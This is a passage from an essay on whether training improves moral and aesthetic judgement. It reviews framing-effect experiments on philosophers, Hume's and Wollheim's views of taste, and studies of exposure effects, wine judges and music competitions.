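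This argument depends on what the horror is a response to. If we learned to recoil from violence only as a sign of bad results, the dilemma does remove those results. But someone who thinks people have a right not to be used in this way will say that our experience of violence taught us to recognise violations of that right. The man on the footbridge still has that right, so for her the case is relevantly like the ones we learned from. Greene can't settle this by describing how the learning works, because they disagree about what we learned to detect. His advice is safer where both sides agree on what a feeling tracks and the example has plainly removed it.

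A more general objection doesn't require taking Greene's side on consequentialism. Even if the unconscious mind draws sound statistical inferences, and our moral intuitions are among its products, sound inference from poor evidence can still lead to false conclusions. Natural selection presumably favoured minds that were sensitive to what affected their own survival and welfare, whether or not it mattered morally. So anyone who uses a moral intuition as a premise should give some reason to trust it. It isn't enough that a sophisticated process produced the intuition, because an equally sophisticated process may have produced the schoolmaster's contempt.

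These positions call for different evidence about the teacher. Railton should want to know how varied her pupils and schools have been, and whether she would judge the same way if the boy and the colleague were people she liked more or less. If her experience was broad and her verdicts are impartial, he has grounds to trust her until he finds reason not to. Greene would also ask who rewarded her, and for what. He could accept her judgement about a joke in an ordinary lesson if she had learned from the pupils themselves. In a dispute between the school and the families across the river, he would want an explicit account of how each policy affects people, and would give little weight to her twenty years of experience.

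Someone who raises the general objection would ask for a reason to trust this particular verdict. The teacher could sometimes give one, if her verdict comes, as Sauer supposes, from her own earlier reasoning about why humiliated children laugh. But that reasoning would support her verdict just as well if a trainee had worked it out the week before.

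## Experiments on people trained in moral judgement

To study whether training improves moral judgement, researchers present a case in two versions that don't differ morally, for example by changing the wording or the order of the questions, and see whether people's verdicts change. Such a change is called a framing effect. It would be more direct to give trained and untrained people the same cases and count their mistakes, but nobody has an agreed list of right answers. Most of the trained people in these experiments are professional philosophers, who consider hypothetical moral cases for a living.

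### The expertise defence

Psychologists first found framing effects in ordinary people, usually university students. This matters to philosophers because they treat verdicts on cases as evidence. They may reject a theory, for instance, because it permits a surgeon to kill one patient for his organs. Some philosophers reply, in what is known as the expertise defence, that students' mistakes are weak evidence about people with years of practice at considering such cases. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this defence needs evidence both that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that they are better. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, and the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it.

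Defenders often argue by analogy. Kirk Ludwig observes that most people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series, but nobody distrusts mathematicians for that reason. Timothy Williamson says that physicists need not stop work to investigate their own skill just because untrained students are bad at experiments. Jesper Ryberg rejects the comparison with mathematics and chess, and Rini answers him in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*.

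Ryberg points out that novices have no strong immediate view of a difficult proof or chess position, because such views come from long experience. But people without philosophical training do have strong immediate views about difficult moral cases. He infers that everyone else has also had whatever experience produces philosophers' moral intuitions. Rini replies that the same reasoning would rule out expertise in physics, medicine and law. Most people readily say how an object will move, what is wrong with a sick friend or whether a defendant is guilty, and we still trust the experts more.

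By Ryberg's test, the teacher's experience has made her an expert at recognising shame, but it may have added nothing to her sense that it is wrong to shame a child. A trainee watching the lesson would probably have no view about whether the boy was ashamed, just as a novice has none about the chess position. But if someone told the trainee that the boy was ashamed, he would condemn the joke as quickly as she does.

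Ryberg also argues that expertise requires some way of telling good judgements from bad ones without relying on the same kind of judgement. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, and chess players find out whether they won, but a philosopher who rejects a theory because its implications seem wrong does not later find out whether she was right. Rini answers that philosophers do test their intuitions, by checking how well each one fits with other intuitions and with principles. She thinks we test perceptions in much the same way, and that the same is true of judgements in physics, medicine and law.

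Her answer works better for law than for medicine. A diagnosis has to fit with other observations, and some of these, such as the patient's death, don't come from the doctor's intuition. Rini mentions checks of this kind but doubts that they are fully independent of medical theory. Checking whether intuitions fit together can expose one that is out of line, but not a fault that they all share, as with the schoolmaster's verdicts on the children from across the river, which fit together very well.

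Rini uses the analogy to help put the burden of proof on philosophers' critics, though she does not claim that it proves philosophers are experts. She thinks the critics would do better to show by experiment that philosophers' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias as anyone else's.

### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of cases, and the order within each pair varied between participants. One pair was the trolley cases of pushing someone off a footbridge and flipping a switch. Another was snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him one's own. A third was a harmless and a fatal instance of the same bad conduct, such as drunk driving.

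Of the philosophers who read about the switch first, 54 per cent rated the switch and the push as morally equal, compared with 73 per cent of those who read about the push first. The figures were 55 and 71 per cent for the other academics, and 53 and 68 per cent for people outside universities. Reading about the push first seems to make people judge the switch more harshly, but reading about the switch first does little to make them judge the push more leniently.

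The order even affected which principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, and many philosophers use this doctrine to explain why the push is worse than the switch. When the switch came first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, but only 46 per cent did when the push came first. Some of them seem to have chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

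Perhaps these philosophers did not know the cases well, or answered without much thought. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to test expertise under more favourable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest.

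Each participant rated the switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). For some the other case was the push, and for others it was the "drop", in which a lever opens a trap door under the victim. The average rating of the switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. Since the midpoint of the scale is 4, participants rated the switch slightly good on average when it came first and slightly bad when it came second. The average rating of the push differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Order changed philosophers' ratings about as much as other academics', and it changed the ratings of participants who had to reflect about as much as those of participants who did not.

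The participants also answered versions of a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another offers a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Of the philosophers who read about deaths, 79 per cent chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent of those who read about people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

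Three-quarters of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40 per cent said that they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20 per cent claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. These comparisons involved fewer people, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. Still, the results give a philosopher who feels that her view of the trolley problem is settled no reason to think that the order of presentation would not affect it.

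One 2012 finding, that the order of the trolley cases affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, did not replicate. About 60 per cent endorsed it in either order. The evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects their principles.

### Point of view, and other biases

People sometimes judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, asked undergraduates about the switch version of the trolley problem. Sixty-five per cent said it was permissible for "you" to throw the switch, and 90 per cent said the same of "John". Hardly any moral theory permits John to throw the switch but forbids you to do so in exactly the same situation.

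Tobia and colleagues asked 49 professional philosophers at a conference the same question and found a difference of the same size in the opposite direction; 89 per cent approved when the person acting was "you" and 64 per cent when it was "John". They also used a story by Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the others if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one villager himself. Among 40 undergraduates, 19 per cent thought that they would be obliged to shoot if they were the visitor, while 53 per cent thought that Jim was obliged to. Among 62 philosophers, 36 per cent thought that they would be obliged to shoot and 9 per cent thought that Jim was.

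Tobia and colleagues consider whether philosophers might be responding to something that matters morally, such as a belief that their own motives are better than Jim's. They reply that anyone who offers this defence must show that philosophers hold the belief and that it is true. But the evidence for the effect is now weak. Tobia and colleagues tested small groups, and a much larger study by Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found no reliable effect of point of view in either philosophers or laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that the effect probably does not exist.

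Horvath and Wiegmann specified their hypotheses in advance and gave moral philosophers and laypeople five cases, each designed to provoke a different bias. In one, a man on a pier sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. If he makes a loud noise, the shark will turn towards him, but it will kill a fisherman on the way. Some participants said how far they agreed that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For others, the statement mentioned the fisherman's death instead. Another case was a version of the disease problem. Two more tested mental accounting, in which people treat equal costs differently because they assign them to different mental budgets, and the decoy effect, in which an unattractive extra option changes people's choice between the others.

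Across the five cases, framing influenced both groups. The effect was slightly smaller for philosophers, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the individual cases, philosophers showed a clear effect only in the disease problem, while laypeople also showed one in the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann regard the shark case as a genuine advantage for philosophers. Wiegmann grants that the result would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for testing several biases at once, though he would bet on a successful replication. Even a real advantage would give the expertise defence limited support because, as Horvath and Wiegmann say, philosophers could not have predicted without experiments where they would have it.

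The evidence on smells and disgust deserves less trust. In another experiment, Tobia and colleagues reported that a clean scent on the questionnaire influenced philosophers about as much as students, again in the opposite direction. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of the research, lists the effect on philosophers as statistically non-significant. It also finds signs of severe publication bias across the literature on disgust and cleanliness, since small studies report much larger effects than big ones, and several replications have failed. This literature includes the experiment that used hypnosis to produce pangs of disgust, which Sinnott-Armstrong cites against intuitions. The review finds some publication bias in research on order effects too, but concludes that these effects are probably real.

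### What a change of verdict proves

Suppose the head shows the teacher recordings of 100 jokes twice, in different orders. Each time, she says whether each joke was wrong, and her two answers differ for 20 of them. The order of the recordings cannot affect whether a joke was wrong, so she was right once and wrong once about each of those 20. That makes 20 mistakes in 200 answers, or 10 per cent, even if she was right both times about the other 80. In general, if a judge changes her verdict in a share f of cases, her average error rate is at least f/2.

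She may well have made more mistakes, because this minimum counts only the ones that the change of order exposes. If she never changes her verdict, the minimum is zero, which is compatible with any error rate. The schoolmaster could watch 100 children from across the river in two different orders and condemn all of them both times, but this consistency would not make his verdicts more accurate.

Each philosopher in the experiments saw the cases in only one order, so we can't tell which of them would have answered differently in the other. But we can calculate the minimum share who would have. If 24 per cent of people call two cases equal in one order and 45 per cent do in the other, at least 21 per cent would have answered differently if the order had been switched. The true share is larger if some people shift in the unexpected direction and cancel out others. Anyone whose answer depends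 on the order is wrong in at least one of the two orders, so on average at least 10.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results on order give the following minimums, if we take the sample percentages at face value.

| Year and participants | Cases rated as equal | Switch first | Switch second | Minimum average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, philosophers | Push and switch | 54% | 73% | 9.5% |
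| 2015, all participants | Push and switch | 24% | 45% | 10.5% |
| 2015, all participants | Drop and switch | 46% | 70% | 12% |
| 2015, specialists in ethics | Push or drop, and switch | 26% | 56% | 15% |
| 2015, other philosophers | Push or drop, and switch | 42% | 52% | 5% |

Specialists in ethics seem to do worse than other philosophers, but this comparison included only 99 ethicists, and the difference may be due to chance.

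Disagreement alone implies more error than this. In the 2015 experiment, about a third of the participants thought that the push and the switch were equally good or bad and about two-thirds did not, so at least a third were wrong whichever answer is right. But a philosopher can always suppose that the others are the ones who are mistaken. A framing effect is harder to dismiss this way, because it is evidence about how she herself might have answered if the questions had come in a different order.

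The minimum level of error stays the same even if philosophers learn the truth about the switch from considering the push, and so are reasonable to change their minds. In that case, those who judged the switch first did so without that lesson, and some of them got it wrong.

The disease problem is different, because people who choose different programmes under different descriptions need not have made a mistake. Both programmes may be acceptable, and the descriptions may not be equivalent in practice. David Mandel suggests that people may naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and the number of deaths as a minimum too. They would then have good reason to prefer the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. If it did, the wording should have had the same influence whether a description came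 first or second, but answers to the second problem moved towards the answers that people typically gave to the first. Participants who knew about framing effects should also have understood that the numbers were exact, yet they were no less affected.

Wording may also influence moral verdicts by changing what people believe about the facts. Thomas (2008) argues in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions* that many framing effects arise this way, and reports an experiment with Eddy Nahmias that gives his view some initial support. For example, if the head tells one governor that a colleague "tore into" a boy and tells another that he "teased" him, the first may imagine a louder voice and a more frightened child. At least one governor will then misjudge the incident, but both can correct themselves by watching a recording. Thomas uses this point against Sinnott-Armstrong,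 because people who correct their picture of the facts have not inferred their moral verdict from another moral belief.

We cannot take ten per cent as the error rate of moral judgement in general. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reports that verdicts on some cases stay stable in any order, while verdicts on doubtful cases shift more easily, and that people become stricter more readily than they become more lenient. Reading another story first is unlikely to make anyone approve of murder for fun. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, ratings of the switch case were close to the middle of the scale and shifted a great deal, whereas ratings of the push case were clearly on the bad side and shifted much less. A teacher who has just heard a savage joke may therefore judge a mild one too harshly, but will probably still recognise an outright humiliation whatever came before it.

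### From philosophers to people who decide real cases

These results count strongly against the claim that training in philosophy generally protects a person's moral judgements from framing, but much less against the teacher. Philosophers practise making arguments and drawing distinctions, and may spend years on one case without having to judge anything quickly. Trolley cases are also unlike the situations in which people learn about right and wrong. A philosopher who is wrong about the switch case never finds out, so Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise gives no reason to expect her to improve with practice.

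The experiments also don't reproduce philosophers' usual way of working. The median time spent on the first trolley case was 49 seconds for participants who weren't told to reflect and 98 seconds for those who were. A philosopher writing an article considers a case for months, compares it with others and reads her critics. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual methods of moral philosophy against these studies, partly by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers the scenarios. This argument may work for the verdicts that philosophers reach after long reflection, but it can hardly work for their rapid verdicts, which experiments of this length do test.

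The teacher can use the same defence for only part of her judgement. She has had feedback about pupils' shame, which is a reason to expect her to recognise it better than a trainee does, however badly philosophers judge trolley cases. She has had no such feedback about whether jokes were wrong, so the results on philosophers are more relevant to that part of her judgement.

There is a little evidence about people whose work involves real decisions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence agents showed larger framing effects in the disease problem than college students did. They also cite Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing research, which found no significant difference in the size of the effects between kinds of participant. The agents' results show that responsibility and experience with risky decisions do not prevent framing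 effects. But intelligence agents rarely get clear feedback, so the study does not settle whether experience with good feedback would prevent them. The disease problem also tests attitudes to risk as much as moral judgement.

None of the experiments on philosophers tested clinicians, judges or ethics consultants on the kinds of case they decide at work. A similar experiment could show experienced teachers and trainees the same recordings of real lessons. Some viewers would see each joke after a savage one, and others would see it after a harmless one. They would all say whether the pupil was ashamed and, separately, whether the joke was wrong. Researchers could check the answers about shame against the pupils' own accounts. If verdicts on the same joke changed with the joke before it, some of them would have to be mistaken, so these changes would give a minimum for errors about wrongness.

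If the experienced teachers recognised shame more accurately than the trainees but their moral verdicts shifted just as much, training would have improved their perception of children without making their moral judgement steadier. If their verdicts shifted less, their moral judgement might have become more accurate or only more fixed. Consistency wouldn't settle which, because the teachers who laughed at every joke about a stammer were consistent too.

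## Immediate judgement in aesthetics

Haidt models moral intuition on aesthetic judgement, and people do often see at once that a painting is good without being able to say why. Many philosophers of art go further than moral intuitionists and hold that nobody can reach an aesthetic verdict by argument or adopt someone else's. Aesthetics, unlike ethics, also has experiments on trained people doing roughly the work they trained for, such as wine judges tasting wine.

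### Why argument does not settle taste

Suppose the school's music teacher plays the head a violin sonata, and he finds it dull. She tells him that the critics admire it, and shows him from the score that it follows all the rules of good composition. Immanuel Kant describes someone in much the same position in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). This person refuses to listen, and would sooner believe that the rules are false, or do not apply here, than let them decide for him. Kant agrees with him, because a judgement of taste rests on the pleasure a person feels in the object, and no proof can supply that pleasure. For the same reason, Kant counts "all tulips are beautiful" as a generalisation from judgements of taste about individual tulips, not as a judgement of taste itself.

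Kant thought that taste is more than a private matter, because someone who calls the sonata beautiful demands that other people agree, which he does not do when he says he likes a certain wine. Kant also thought that taste can change. In another of his examples, a young poet stays convinced that his poem is beautiful, whatever his friends and the public tell him, and changes his mind only after practice has sharpened his judgement. On Kant's view, other people's opinions could properly make the poet hesitate, but they could never convince him that he was wrong, and he had to wait until the poem struck him differently.

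Frank Sibley's argument in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) depends less on pleasure. It concerns words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish", which take more than good eyesight and ordinary intelligence to apply. We might call a vase delicate because of its pale colours and thin curves, but another vase with those features may be insipid. Someone could accept any list of such features, however long, and still deny without contradiction that the vase is delicate. At most, a list can rule a description out, since a picture painted entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. On Sibley's account, a critic who mentions the curve of the vase is directing other people's attention in the hope that they will see the delicacy for themselves, rather than proving that it is there.

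Sibley's claim is only about what follows logically from the list, so it allows that nine in ten pale, thin vases might be delicate. A person with no eye for delicacy could then guess well from a description. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, colour and thinness would be valid cues to delicacy, though the person could not notice the delicacy itself.

### Seeing for oneself

Richard Wollheim made this idea a principle in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980). According to his acquaintance principle, a judgement of aesthetic value must be based on first-hand experience of the work, and people can pass it on to one another only within very narrow limits. He contrasted such judgements with moral knowledge, which he thought people can pass on. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, reports that Wollheim spent an average of two hours looking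 at a painting before he judged it, and believed that first impressions often mislead. The American critic Clement Greenberg was known for judging a painting in the first split second. Both men's judgements were immediate in the philosophers' sense, because they relied on experience of the painting and not on an argument, but only Greenberg's were rapid.

The principle faces several objections. Nobody alive has seen Phidias's statue of Zeus at Olympia, but ancient writers who knew it thought it magnificent, so it is hard to believe that we know nothing of its merits. People also act on what others tell them about beauty. A walker may drive four hours to a valley that a friend has called beautiful, and the drive would make little sense if she had no reason to believe him. Even where experience matters, it need not be experience of the work itself. We can learn a great deal about a performance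 from a good recording, and a description may be enough for some conceptual art, such as the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917.

The best evidence for the principle is the way people talk. "The film is three hours long, though I haven't seen it" is an ordinary remark, but "the film is wonderful, though I haven't seen it" sounds wrong. Most people who hadn't seen it would say that it is supposed to be wonderful. Robert Hopkins distinguishes two explanations of why we are reluctant to rely on testimony here. One is that testimony can't give us aesthetic knowledge. The other is that it can, but some further norm forbids us to use it, much as a person doing a crossword should not look up the answers. Aaron Meskin has offered the more mundane explanation that testimony about art is often unreliable, because people disagree so much and are prone to snobbery. If he is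 right, the principle has more to do with the reliability of critics than with the nature of beauty, and we could relax it for a critic with a proven record.

The objections are convincing if the question is what a person may believe. The walker justifiably believes that the valley is beautiful before she leaves home. But she doesn't yet find it beautiful. If "aesthetic judgement" means that response, as it does for Kant, nobody else can make the judgement for her.

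### Hume's trained judge

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume thought it natural to look for a standard of taste, a rule that would reconcile people's different sentiments or at least decide between them. He denied that beauty is a quality in objects themselves, but he compared it to colour. We call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight an object's true colour, even if we think colour exists only in the mind. In the same way, some people's responses to a poem can be better evidence of its beauty than others'. Hume calls these people true judges and describes them by five characteristics.

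Hume's good judges have delicacy, meaning they notice small things. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. The company laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Practice improves delicacy, because a beginner has only a confused impression of a work, while an experienced judge can pick out the merits and faults of each part. Comparison teaches the judge how good things can be. Even the coarsest painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject, and a person who has seen nothing better may admire it greatly. The judge must also put aside prejudice, including her friendship or quarrel with the author, and try to see the work as its intended audience would.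 Finally, good sense lets her grasp how the parts fit together and what the work is for, and helps her keep her prejudices in check.

Hume's theory of how training makes judgement reliable differs from Kahneman and Klein's in two ways. He does not trust even a practised judge's first impression. He writes that a "hurry of thought" on first reading obscures a work's real beauty, and he recommends going through the work more than once. He also says little about feedback. The wine tasters found out that they were right, but most critics never get such confirmation. Practice could therefore make critics better at noticing differences between works without making them better at judging which works are good.

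It is not obvious which part of Hume's theory is the standard of taste. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, observes that Hume appears to offer several standards while suggesting that there is only one. They include a set of rules, an ideal spectator and the test of time. In the best-known passage of his essay, Hume identifies the standard as the joint verdict of true judges, wherever they are to be found.

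### The circle of judges and works

That passage is open to the objection that Hume's theory is circular. We recognise good works by the fact that good judges admire them, and good judges by the fact that they admire good works. Any group whose members like the same things could meet both conditions. The teachers in the staff room where everyone laughed at jokes about stammers could have said that the jokes were funny because people with a sense of humour laughed at them, and that those people had a sense of humour because they laughed at funny jokes.

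Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that we can recognise some of the judge's characteristics without knowing which works are good. Good sense and freedom from prejudice are useful in a law court as well as in a gallery, and finding the key in the cask showed that the tasters had delicate palates. Rawls tries to avoid a similar circle by identifying competent moral judges by their general traits rather than their verdicts.

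This reply avoids the circularity but does not establish a standard of beauty. Finding the key proved that there was iron in the wine, but not that iron makes wine worse. Someone who enjoyed a hint of iron could have detected it just as accurately. Similarly, the teacher's skill at seeing that a boy is ashamed does not show that she is right to believe nobody should shame him for a laugh.

Jerrold Levinson raised a further difficulty in 2002 when he asked why somebody who is content with coarse paintings should care what Hume's true judges like, even if we could find them. His answer begins with masterpieces that have gone on pleasing people in different periods and cultures. If a critic responds fully to those, her other recommendations are also likely to lead to experiences worth having. The masterpieces therefore provide a test of critics that doesn't depend on the critics' own opinions.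 Hume had similarly appealed to lasting works, remarking that the Homer who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier was still admired in Paris and London.

Hume also provides an awkward test of this idea. He thought that anyone who ranked John Bunyan equal to Joseph Addison was as plainly wrong as someone who thought a pond was as big as the ocean. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since become a classic, while few people now read Addison except to study his period. If survival over time is the standard, one of the best-trained critics of the eighteenth century was badly wrong about a case he thought obvious. Otherwise, we need some other reason to think that lasting works are good.

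### Impressionists in the library

One reason for doubt is that people tend to like what they have seen before, even if they don't remember seeing it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) proposed that the effect helps keep famous paintings famous, because museums and publishers reproduce them and the public comes to like them by seeing them repeatedly.

Cutting tested this idea with 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures. The pictures in each pair were by the same artist, in the same style and on the same kind of subject, and usually dated from within a few years of each other. To estimate how often people had seen each picture, he and an assistant searched the Cornell University libraries for reproductions and found 4,232 in 980 books. He then showed the pairs to 166 students for about eight seconds each and asked which picture they liked better. The students chose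 the more often reproduced picture 59 per cent of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures. The figure was the same whether or not they had taken art history courses, though only 27 had. Sixty-three children aged six to nine, who had had much less time to see Impressionist pictures, chose the more often reproduced one 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

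These results could also mean that publishers choose better pictures and that adults recognise them as better, so Cutting changed the exposure himself. At the start of 21 lectures on perception, he projected a few pictures for two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, he showed the less reproduced picture of each of 51 pairs four times and the more reproduced one once. At the final test, 116 students preferred the more reproduced picture 48 per cent of the time. Students in the first experiment, who had not seen the pictures in class, had preferred it in 57 per cent of the same comparisons.

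The pictures had not changed, so at least nine choices in a hundred depended on what students happened to have seen before lectures. The same kind of calculation applies to philosophers who see moral cases in different orders. Here it gives a minimum for how many choices were unsteady, but not for how many were wrong, because the students said only which picture they liked, and liking one Monet more than another isn't a mistake. If exposure counts as training, it trained these students to prefer familiar pictures regardless of their quality.

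Cutting goes further and says he does not believe that viewers simply pick the better picture. He quotes Kenneth Clark, a director of the National Gallery in London, who as a boy of nine or ten would declare with perfect confidence that one picture was good and another bad. Clark was later inclined to call his whole career "a long, harmless confidence trick". But Cutting's experiments can't establish that quality has no influence. He matched each picture with a similar one by the same major painter, so the students had little difference in quality to detect.

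### Seeing more of a bad painting

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues tested whether exposure also makes people like bad pictures. They used landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose paintings of glowing cottages sold widely but appalled critics. According to *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, a critical essay on this research, over 100 students at the University of Leeds rated how much they liked each of 48 Kinkades and 12 Millais on a ten-point scale. Some had already seen the pictures in class, either once or four to five times, while a control group saw them only when rating them.

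| Average liking out of 10 | Control group | After repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Kinkade | 5.8 | 4.92 |
| Millais | 5.22 | 5.67 |

The control group liked Kinkade more than Millais, and the students who had seen the pictures repeatedly liked Kinkade less. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who thinks that experience educates taste. Meskin and colleagues infer that the effect of exposure depends on a picture's value, because repeated looking gives people a chance to notice what is good or bad in it. Only the drop in liking for Kinkade is reliable, however. The increase for Millais was not statistically significant, although the University of Leeds announced in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that students had liked his paintings more after exposure.

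Quality may explain this, but so may other differences between the two painters. The students saw four times as many paintings by Kinkade as by Millais, and may have grown tired of Kinkade's cottages. Reputation may also have influenced them, since more of the participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade, according to Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms*. Ruling out these explanations would require many painters of each kind, all unknown to the students.

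*The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* also objects that Meskin and colleagues assumed which paintings were bad. Their own search for another bad artist to use in later experiments came close to the circle of judges and works. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) recount in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* that they considered Armen Eloyan but decided not to use his pictures because they came to like them, and bad paintings should have pleased them less and less. But if researchers discard every painting that people come to like, they will find that exposure makes people dislike the ones that remain.

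Nanay identifies a limitation in both experiments that matters for a theory of training. The students judged the same pictures they had seen before, whereas a trained critic has to judge new ones. Seeing one Sisley repeatedly might make a student like that picture without affecting her opinion of any other Sisley. Nanay would like experiments on whether exposure to a style changes how people judge unfamiliar works in that style, and he suspects that it can. Many influential film critics grew up watching Antonioni and Bergman in the 1960s and now admire directors such as Béla Tarr, who compose their shots in a similar way. The critics may have learned to see what is good in such films, or they may merely have become used to them.

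What people do while they look may matter too. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, Belke, Leder and Carbon report that people came to prefer challenging portraits when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they were merely exposed to them. The practice Hume describes is closer to repeated evaluation than to seeing a Monet for two seconds before a lecture, so the result gives him some support, though it concerns how much people liked the portraits, not how good the portraits were.

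### Why works last

Cutting's findings also weaken the appeal to lasting works. Suppose museums acquire three in ten good paintings and one in ten mediocre ones. Acquisition then triples the odds that a painting is good. But if the public comes to like whatever hangs in museums, an acquired painting would stay popular for a hundred years whether it was good or mediocre, so its popularity adds no evidence beyond the museum's original choice.

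Lasting admiration is better evidence when familiarity could not have produced it. The painter Gustave Caillebotte bought his Impressionist friends' works when many people considered them unsellable. When he left his collection to the French state in 1894, the painter Jean-Léon Gérôme reportedly called such art filth. The Impressionists therefore had to win over a public that was used to other kinds of art. Even so, Cutting found no sign that Caillebotte had chosen especially well. Students preferred the pictures he collected to similar ones by the same artists 47.5 per cent of the time. They did prefer pictures in the Musée d'Orsay, the Paris museum that now holds much of the collection, but this preference disappeared once Cutting allowed for how often books reproduced them.

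Homer's lasting fame is stronger evidence of quality than the fame of a painting that has spent a century in one museum, because he has pleased readers in different languages and under different religions, and no single institution promoted him throughout. These audiences were not fully independent, since each generation of schoolmasters taught the books it had been taught, but lasting fame is still some evidence that a work is good. Equally good poems may have been lost because nobody happened to copy them, so the fact that a work was forgotten is very little evidence that it was not good.

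### Wine judges and musicians

Robert Hodgson, an oceanographer who became a winemaker, wanted to know why his wines won gold medals at some competitions and nothing at others. He persuaded the organisers of the California State Fair wine competition to let him test their judges. He tested 65 to 70 judges a year between 2005 and 2008, and published the results in 2008. Each panel of four tasted a flight of 30 wines, in which some wines appeared three times, poured from the same bottle. The judges did not know which glasses held the same wine.

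Only about one judge in ten put all three glasses of the same wine in a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold. If a judge gives identical glasses a bronze, a silver and a gold, at least two of the three verdicts must be wrong. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, just as philosophers' verdicts shifted less in the push case than in the switch case.

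All three glasses held the same wine, so neither reputation nor familiarity with a label can explain these differences. The judges' scores reflected a good deal of chance as well as whatever they could detect of the wine's quality. Hume's advice to rely on a joint verdict should reduce the effect of chance. If judges make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is that size divided by the square root of the number of judges, so four judges halve it. But Hodgson's later comparison of 13 American competitions makes even panels look unreliable. Of 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47 per cent won at least one gold medal, but 84 per cent of those won nothing at some other competition.

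Chia-Jung Tsay found a different problem in music: professional musicians identified competition winners more accurately from silent video than from sound, though nearly all of them had said that sound mattered most. In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013), she played people six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international classical competitions and asked them to identify the winners. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The musicians were right about 47 per cent of the time with silent video, about 26 per cent with sound alone, and about 30 per cent with both. Novices did about as well as the musicians with silent video.

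The experiment doesn't show that musicians can't hear quality, because the players were all outstanding, six seconds is a very short excerpt, and the right answer was whatever the jury had decided after watching and listening to whole performances. The players' movements may have influenced the jury, in which case the silent clips helped people predict a bias. Or perhaps a player who is visibly absorbed in the music also tends to play better. Reputation and familiarity are unlikely explanations when the viewers don't know the players. Samuel Mehr and colleagues replicated Tsay's effect in 2018 but warned that it is hard to interpret. The experiment does establish that years of training had not taught these musicians which cues would help them match the jury's verdict, although they felt sure they knew.

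### Whether morality needs a first-hand response

Wollheim's contrast between aesthetic and moral knowledge seems right at first. The head of the school did not see the lesson, but he could learn from an honest and detailed complaint that the colleague had treated the boy badly. On Wollheim's view, he could not judge the boy's violin playing from an equally honest report that it was graceful. Ross's principles widen the difference, because a person can use them to reason from a description of an injury to a moral reason against the act, whereas regular metre, in Sibley's example, counts in favour of one poem and against another.

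Moral and aesthetic judgements differ less when they use thick concepts, such as "humiliating" and "delicate". No list of late laughs and red faces entails that a joke was humiliating, just as pale colours don't entail that a vase is delicate. But a person can still recognise a humiliation without having witnessed it.

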